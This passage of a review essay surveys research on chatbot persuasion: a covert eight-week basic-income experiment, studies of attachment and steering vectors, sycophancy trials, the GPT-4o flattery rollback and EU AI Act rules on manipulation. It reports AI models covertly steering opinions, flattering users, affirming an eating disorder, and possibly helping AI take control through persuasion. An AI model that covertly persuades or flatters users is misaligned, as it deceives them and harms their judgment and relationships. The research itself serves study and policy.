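For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another AI model could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip, so that the service would feel familiar. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

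In August 2026, researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, each of which used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Participants earned money for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

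The covert instruction was mild. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or a similar subject, the chatbot was to explain basic income and add one or two sentences for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted. The researchers chose basic income because many Americans have no firm view of it and it relates to everyday worries about work. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

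At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about the policy. The table compares each kind of persuasion with a group that received neither.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
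| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect only just reached statistical significance. Its margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 SD, and the researchers had planned to test only for movement in the chatbot's direction. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect and no clear sign that an effect was growing.

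### Few openings, and little effect when they came

To change someone's mind, a message has to reach them and they have to accept it. The covert chatbot had trouble with both steps.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the covert group had still not encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Other political subjects would probably have been harder to raise, because economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

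Some of the mentions did not clearly argue the assigned side. When only the others are counted, people in the covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations each over the eight weeks. The experiment therefore tested ordinary use with an occasional brief argument rather than repeated persuasion.

The rarity of these arguments doesn't explain the whole result, though. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered at least one by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed opinions only through those conversations, the entire 0.034 SD effect came from about half of the group, and the effect on that half was about 0.07 SD (0.034 / 0.51). That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

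The effect on opinions was no larger in the third of people predicted to give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them than in the third predicted to give it the fewest. The researchers based these predictions on each person's conversations from the first four weeks. The first group went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the second. This is limited evidence against a cumulative effect, because one extra brief argument might shift opinions by only a few hundredths of an SD, and the experiment was too small to detect such a difference between the groups.

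The models could argue the case well enough. When the researchers tested both on paid survey takers before the launch, a single conversation moved opinions by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other. A more likely explanation is that the covert remarks were too short. For example, a user who had asked about household bills got an aside on basic income and then returned to the bills. In conversations where the chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

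Timing probably exaggerates the contrast between the two methods. People gave their views straight after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert remark. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose own messages had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those whose messages had done so in the previous seven days. People chose what to talk about, so these groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with an effect that fades. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the 0.36 SD lasted, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

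### What users noticed

People in the covert group found the service slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they trusted it about as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. Since the researchers paid them to use the service, the number of messages may not show what dissatisfied customers would do.

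Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make the chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, and users would then be more likely to notice and leave. Outsiders could also detect the persuasion by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing its answers. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and newspapers soon reported it.

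Noticing an attempt to persuade does not necessarily protect people from it. Participants found the open conversation far more biased than the covert service, yet it still changed their opinions about ten times as much. But they had not chosen to have that conversation, and outside a study many would presumably have ended it.

### How far the result generalises

Covert persuasion was easier in this experiment than it would usually be. Opinions on basic income are not very firm, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have backed similar ideas. The researchers also paid people to chat and added features that steered them towards economics. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on opinions about abortion or in a presidential election.

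Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. A company less worried about being found out could give its chatbot a bolder instruction. It could also train the model to persuade, which made models more persuasive in the British experiments described earlier, or give the model slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the covert arguments began, whereas some people have used theirs for years.

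Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded. Unlike the Reddit users, they had agreed to take part.

People who believe that influence must work through a person's own reasoning would find covert steering unacceptable even if its effect is small. A company that told its chatbot to steer users covertly would be treating all of them as people to steer, including the 40% who never encountered the subject.

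### How long one conversation lasts

Repeated conversations can add up only if part of each change in opinion lasts until the next conversation. Velez and colleagues ran a pilot during the familiarisation period that measured whether it does. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account.

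The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10 SD, and about nine weeks after the instructions ended it was 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance. At that rate, someone who returned to the subject every three weeks would still retain more than half of the shift from one conversation when the next began. The pilot also suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle in the basic income experiment, because covert persuasion had about five times the effect once the researchers made sure that people discussed the subject. However, opinions on social media may be easier to change.

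How much the change in opinion fades varies a lot between studies. The conversations about conspiracy theories still had their effect after two months, while most of the shift in opinion on British policy was gone when researchers checked five to ten months later.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that a shift in moral judgment lasted at least two weeks. They asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight actions were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the actions, the chatbot discussed the case and secretly tried to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. For the other four, it talked about something neutral, such as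 cats and dogs.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shift looks real, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift and found that ratings of actions people had not discussed did not change within the five minutes. The researchers argue that the persuasion lasted, since the ratings it had lowered did not rise again over the following two weeks. But ratings above 5 for undiscussed actions also fell significantly in those two weeks, so part of the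 fall after two weeks would probably have happened without any persuasion.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the chatbot's arguments and how much came from thinking about a case for five minutes, because the neutral chats were about something else. A better control chat would discuss the teacher and the ruler without taking a side. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, so their broader moral outlook may have changed little.

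### Returning to the same subject

Few researchers have brought people back for several conversations on one subject. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, did so with 576 Americans. Some talked about packaging and waste with a speaking animated character: a beluga whale, an imitation of Greta Thunberg or Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The whale described changes in the Arctic and linked people's shopping to its home. Others talked to a text chatbot or to nobody. Everyone then picked from pairs of products, such as two shampoos, that cost the same but differed in how much packaging they had.

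Immediately after the conversations, people who had talked to any of the four animated characters picked on average 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products, out of four, than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot made no difference. Two months later, 287 people returned. Those who had talked to the whale picked 0.66 more low-packaging products than the no-conversation group, and no other group differed reliably from the no-conversation group.

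The whale may not have been more effective than the other three characters, since its group did not do reliably better than theirs. The later result also does not show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months, because the researchers had invited people to another session in between, and a technical fault lost many of that session's records. After one more conversation, no group improved more than the group that had no conversation. We can learn little about repetition from this, because half of the whale group had already picked the low-packaging option all four times and could not score any higher. The products were only pictures on a screen, so the trial did not measure what people bought.

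*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected a more regular series of conversations. In 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly ten-turn conversations with the same model about the same subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). The model had instructions to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and never to let the user change the subject, and on-screen cards encouraged users to challenge it. After each session, people rated how much it had changed their views, how firmly they still held their original arguments and how human the model seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

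Everyone discussed the subject every week, so these conversations avoid a problem that limited the basic income experiment, which had too few openings to discuss its subject. Researchers can use them to see whether people report less change in the fourth week than in the first, or whether a model comes to seem more human. But there was no control group that had no conversations, so the data cannot show how much the chats themselves changed anyone's mind. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four weeks, and those who did may have been unusually interested in talking to an AI.

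None of these studies compared one persuasive conversation with several on the same subject. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to one, four or ten conversations with either a persuasive chatbot or a balanced one, then asking for their views a month after the last conversation. If ten conversations changed opinions no more than one did, much of the worry about slow persuasion would be hard to justify.

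### Laboratory power and real-world influence

Commentators disagree about what the laboratory results mean for ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can persuade people who talk to them, but argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is modest for a technology that can outargue champion debaters.

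Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI's persuasive power in the 2026 US midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily, and Democrats beat their polling by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

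Much of this evidence is indirect. Advertisements made with AI are still one-way messages, and elections depend on much besides campaign messages. The Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements. Influence operations that get caught may also be clumsier than those that don't. Tadepalli's most relevant example is a campaign that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and between 10% and 20% of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand voters the campaign tried to reach.

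In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding attention. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper on debaters and canvassers, reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations. Linch objects that people were giving away fractions of a pound, which may not predict how they would respond to a request for a substantial sum.

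In the secret experiment on Reddit, the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds, according to Linch. This doesn't necessarily contradict the sceptics, because people on that forum had asked for counterarguments. The chatbots already had their attention, which the text-messaging campaign could not get.

Other people expect the gap between persuasion in the laboratory and in everyday life to narrow. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI systems are reasonably likely to become better than the best human persuaders in the near future, and that this could help them take control from people. Even without a takeover, such systems could spread false beliefs or lock people into preferences they would have abandoned after more thought. This forecast is consistent with today's systems having little effect on elections.

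Chatbots may also gain influence simply because people bring them more of their decisions. Conversations about voting are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75%. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would have four or five on these subjects in eight weeks, though a few enthusiasts probably account for many of them. If more people ask a chatbot how to vote, it could influence them without having to bring up basic income in a conversation about household bills, and even a one-point shift could decide a close race.

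People bring up many personal decisions themselves, which gives a chatbot an opening to persuade them. The woman who bought the sleep course asked about her sleep night after night, and people in the book experiment opened the chat to choose a book. Most voters were protected from the covert chatbot because they gave it few such openings. Its small effect on opinions about basic income is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot can do when it sells something its users are asking about.

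## How trust, reliance and attachment change with repeated use

A month of conversation with a chatbot may change how a user relates to it, even if her political opinions barely change. She may come to trust it, expecting it to be competent and honest. She may rely on it, by acting on its advice or asking it before she asks anyone else. Or she may become attached to it, so that losing it would upset her. These changes need not happen together, just as a driver can rely completely on a satnav without feeling anything for it.

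### Five days of relationship advice

The Google DeepMind trial mentioned earlier, which Akbulut and colleagues published in September 2026, followed 992 people through five daily conversations about their relationships. Each lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as boundaries with a draining friend. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot with a memory of earlier sessions, one with a profile from a survey, or one that started fresh every day.

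After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day on this scale, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. People also rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful as the week went on. None of these ratings rose faster with memory or a profile, and average closeness was almost identical in the three groups (4.16 to 4.22). People did notice the tailoring, and rated both tailored chatbots as much more personalised than the plain one (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the profile).

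So people can grow closer to a chatbot that keeps no memory of them from one day to the next. Familiarity may be enough to produce this closeness, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the conversation topics may have contributed. They ranged from describing an ideal relationship to planning a difficult conversation, and discussing them might make people feel closer to any listener.

On day one, people whose chatbot tailored its advice said they were less willing to act on it than people with the plain chatbot did. The difference was d = -0.35 for the memory group and d = -0.41 for the profile group, or between 0.3 and 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Willingness then rose in all three groups, and fastest in the profile group, which Akbulut and colleagues describe as catching up. The estimated rates imply that the profile group had closed roughly half of its gap by day five.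 Willingness did not rise reliably faster in the memory group than in the plain chatbot group.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found it presumptuous when a chatbot they had just met seemed to know them, and then got used to it. That can't explain the memory group's results, because its chatbot had no memories on day one. But the researchers point out that it had the same personalisation instructions as the profile chatbot, which may have caused the difference. According to these instructions, the model knew "so much about the user" and few of its replies should be generic. A model that followed them while knowing nothing about the user could easily have sounded odd.

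A one-day study would have suggested that tailoring makes people less willing to take a chatbot's advice. This reluctance might have been attributed to the use of personal information, although one of the two groups was just as reluctant when its chatbot had none. One day would also have been too short to show that closeness grew in all three groups. A five-day study of the memory chatbot alone would have made memory appear to cause this closeness, which grew just as much without it.

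On the last day, the researchers tested whether participants had come to rely too much on AI. They asked participants for up to 20 uses for a paper clip and offered AI suggestions, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Participants believed they would lose part of a bonus for impossible answers. Neither tailored group accepted more of the impossible suggestions than the group with the plain chatbot. The memory group accepted slightly more of the sensible ones (d = 0.17), which hardly counts as relying too much.

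Memory seemed to make people more open. A second model counted the personal facts, feelings, opinions and experiences that people mentioned, and the count grew fastest in the memory group. But that group did not rate its conversations as deeper or more intimate than the other groups rated theirs. People may therefore not have noticed how much more they were sharing, though an operator would still learn more about them.

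Over the five days, people in the plain and memory groups became less comfortable asking others for advice. In the profile group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire feels like a machine, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and can more easily replace one. That would not explain why comfort also fell in the plain group, whose chatbot recalled nothing.

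### When enjoyment falls and attachment grows

Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but someone may keep scrolling through a social media feed after they have stopped enjoying it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this can happen with chatbots, in two trials with 3,534 people in total.

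The researchers needed a chatbot whose efforts to form a relationship they could turn up or down. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, so they trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers that pushes those internal values towards relationship-seeking replies. If *h* is the model's internal state and *v* the vector, the steered state is *h* + λ*v*. Setting λ to 1 adds the whole vector, −1 subtracts it, and 0 leaves the state unchanged. At the high end, the model joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences, disclosed more about "itself" over time and showed an interest in the user. At the low end, it was cold and formal. Users can't override steering through conversation as easily as they can override written instructions.

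In a check with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed almost as coherent. The researchers then assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1, and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly varied the subject (personal matters or British politics) and whether the model could use earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

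The table compares the relationship-seeking settings (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), in points out of 100.

| Measure | Difference between the settings | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | Relationship-seeking 11 points higher in the first session | Lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session |
| How helpful it was | No reliable difference | Little change |
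| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher on average | Fell overall, and faster with more relationship-seeking |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher on average | Rose overall, and faster with more relationship-seeking |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end | Measured only before and after |

People found the warmer chatbots less engaging with use and slowly came to like the colder ones more. Yet they also grew sadder about parting from the warmer ones. This sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so part of it may have been a response to the ending.

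Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Goodbyes were also fairly common at the coldest setting, so not all of them show affection.

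Averages hide differences between people. Nearly half of participants came to like and want the chatbot more, but 23% came to want it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this second pattern as a possible sign of dependence, though it is based on survey answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction. They estimate that one extra person would show it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

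The warmer chatbots slightly improved people's mood after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month. The chatbots made no detectable difference to loneliness, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing.

### Why a moderate dose worked best

Enjoyment, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at about λ = 0.5 rather than at the strongest setting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. A little humour and interest is pleasant, but a chatbot that gushes, or talks about experiences it cannot have had, reminds people that they are talking to a machine. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. Garbled replies are unlikely to have caused the decline at higher settings, given the earlier check on coherence.

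Ordinary products are already fairly close to the level of relationship-seeking that made people most attached. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking, with the median 2025 model corresponding to a setting of about 0.28. A critic who looked only for declarations of love would therefore miss the milder friendliness that has this effect.

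As in the DeepMind trial, memory had little effect on attachment. It increased how much people saw the chatbot as a friend by three points out of 100. People also found the friendlier models more personalised, even when the chatbot had no memory, so warmth can give users the impression that a chatbot knows them.

### Choosing AI over people

Attachment to a chatbot would matter less if it didn't affect people's other relationships. Shi and colleagues, whose five-minute experiments shifted people's choice of listener, also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, 981 people said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and separately whether they would choose a human. People could say yes to both, so the two percentages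 can add up to more than 100%.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People who talked to AI daily but kept to impersonal subjects hardly changed in how much they preferred it for personal matters, so daily use alone did not create that preference. In the open-ended group, which is the most like ordinary users, the preference rose almost as much as in the personal group, although only about a tenth of the open-ended group's conversations were mainly emotional.

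People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end of the trial. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between topics, because people who already leaned towards AI may have said more that invited sympathy. The trial also lost many participants, and the researchers could analyse fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 who enrolled. People who say they prefer AI may also still call their friends.

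### Flattery and the people around the user

Sycophancy may speed up this shift. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it is. They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they had done nothing wrong in 51% of cases.

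In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After one eight-round conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. One reason may be that the sycophantic chatbot said less about the other person's point of view.

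In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which agreeing with the user could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions used the same model, and none had access to earlier conversations.

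By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70, d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with other people.

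Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Friends take more effort to talk to, because they need the background explained, have problems of their own and sometimes disagree. People in the neutral group felt noticeably better understood by humans than by the chatbot, but this gap had almost disappeared in the sycophantic group. The narrowing of the gap statistically accounted for a good part of the fall in satisfaction. This analysis can't prove that it caused the fall, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to feel understood.

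The effects were small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow or level off. They were no larger among people with weak social networks, which suggests that flattery also affects people who aren't lonely.

As the weeks passed, people felt better understood by the chatbot in the sycophancy trial but less understood in the steering trial. The sycophancy trial used GPT-4o and personal dilemmas, while the steering trial used an older Meta model and had half of the participants talk about politics. People had 12 conversations in one trial and about 20 in the other. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, so neither trial gives a general rule about how people feel in their second month with a chatbot.

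### How training can reward flattery

A developer could avoid most of this by building a less flattering chatbot, but users often prefer the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

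Training on users' ratings can teach a model to flatter, depending on how much their approval counts towards an answer's score. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total.

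The timing of the ratings adds to the problem. A user can click a thumbs-up seconds after reading that she was right to stop speaking to her brother, but she may regret the decision months later. In the steering trial, first-session ratings overstated the long-run appeal of the friendlier models and did not predict that users' sadness at parting would grow.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

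OpenAI's second statement, *expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* summarises the diagnosis as the new reward weakening the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

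OpenAI had also tested the update on a small share of users before the full release. But those trials measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the model. A flattering model can do well on all of these, so the trials had the same weakness as the training they were supposed to check.

The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where users tire of flattery, but it may not be enough. People in the three-week sycophancy trial kept rating the flattering chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one, even as they became less satisfied with the people around them. To detect this, a developer would have to ask users about their lives as well as about the product.

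### Memory and later models

Memory can make flattery worse by giving the model information about what a user would like to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) gave models two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. With this context, models tended to agree with users more. Short user profiles had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

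*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with giving models the old conversations, and found that models were more sycophantic with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step where software extracts what to remember. This may be because a note such as "believes her boss is against her" records the user's opinion but omits the conversation in which the model questioned it.

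These tests examined how models behaved, not how people reacted to them. The results are somewhat at odds with the trials in which memory had little effect on users' attachment. But memory could make a chatbot more agreeable without making users feel closer to it, and the DeepMind researchers did not report how sycophantic their chatbots were.

Developers have reduced sycophancy in later models but have not eliminated it. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to results quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then used training material on such guidance for its next models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the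 sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationships.

That is a large improvement, though the company that made it also measured it. The differences between subjects also matter, because an average would hide most of the problem. The same chatbot may give a user a frank answer about a tax rule but flatter her by saying she was right in a disagreement with her sister.

### What this means for persuasion

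The trials mostly did not test whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive as people grow attached to it. They measured how people felt about the chatbot, and only some also measured what people believed or were willing to do.

| Study | Length | Trust, reliance or attachment | Beliefs and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Closeness, competence, personal disclosure | Willingness to act on advice, but no opinions on an issue |
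| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Enjoyment, sadness at parting, wish for companionship | Whether AI is conscious |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | 28 days | Preferred partner for personal issues | None reported |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Feeling understood, preferred adviser | Certainty and intention to act on advice |
| Cheng and colleagues | One conversation | Trust, wish to return | Who was right in a conflict, willingness to make amends |

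The study by Cheng and colleagues found the clearest effect on a belief about the user's own life, but it involved only one conversation. In another study, which lasted three weeks, people who used a sycophantic chatbot had stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who used a neutral one, but were no more certain of their own views. The two studies used different comparisons, so they don't show that the effect on certainty fades.

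Kirk and colleagues found that after a month of use, people with relationship-seeking models scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on the belief that AI is really conscious than people with relationship-avoiding ones. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which could be chance. Most people still thought that AI was not conscious. The models had not been instructed to argue that AI is conscious, but a model that talks as if it had feelings gives users a kind of evidence for it, which is misleading if the model has no feelings.

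No trial here measured whether attachment makes a person easier to persuade of something else. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, trust in the service rose slightly before the covert arguments began, yet opinions still barely changed. But every participant had the same weeks of familiarisation, so the experiment can't show what effect that trust had.

Researchers could test whether a relationship with a chatbot makes it more persuasive by having volunteers use either a warm or a formal one for four weeks. That chatbot would then recommend one of two similar products to half of each group, while an unfamiliar chatbot gave the other half the same recommendation in the same words. If people followed the familiar chatbot's recommendation more often, and the warm familiar one's most often, the relationship would account for some of the persuasion. Researchers would have to tell volunteers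 beforehand that a chatbot might try to influence a minor purchase.

Attachment could also increase a chatbot's influence without making any message more convincing, because someone who takes her worries to a chatbot instead of a friend gives it more chances to persuade her. The trials show people moving toward confiding in chatbots instead of friends.

This may be the greater danger for the woman who bought the sleep course. If she had also told a friend about her insomnia, the friend might have mentioned the free guides or asked who was selling the course.

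## Can the limits be written into law and developers' rules?

When a chatbot recommends a course, a user with no friend to ask about who is selling it depends on rules that bind the chatbot's operator. The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI, New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, and developers have written rules for their own models. Most of these rules deal better with a single bad message than with the gradual effect of months of ordinary ones.

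### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of uses of AI, two of which concern influence. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both apply to developers and operators. The Article 5 bans took effect in February 2025, and since August 2025 a company that breaks them has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

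The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, explain how regulators should interpret these bans, but do not bind courts. Each ban applies only if all of its conditions are met. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the same conditions for Article 5(1)(a). Any commercial chatbot meets the condition that someone has put an AI system on the market or into use, but the other conditions are harder to meet.

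Article 5(1)(a) applies only to systems that use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages. Despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to intend the manipulation, because a model may learn it from its training data or from human feedback. A company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The influence need not be hidden, since the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. On that point the law is closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues.

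Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability, whatever technique it uses. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which can include debt or temporary unemployment. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can feel lonely, but the European Commission adds that exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

The technique or exploitation must also aim to materially distort behaviour, or have that effect. Under Article 5(1)(a), this means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have. An informed decision requires knowing the available options, so a chatbot can impair this ability by what it leaves out. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react. This works badly for tailored messages, which may each have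 only one reader, so the Commission allows regulators to consider a particular person instead. Article 5(1)(b) does not require proof that the person's ability to decide was impaired, because it is meant to protect people who may already find it hard to resist.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The ban therefore requires both damage to the person's decision-making and a bad outcome, the two kinds of harm that El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish. Someone who manipulates people into buying a useful product at a fair price probably does not break the ban.

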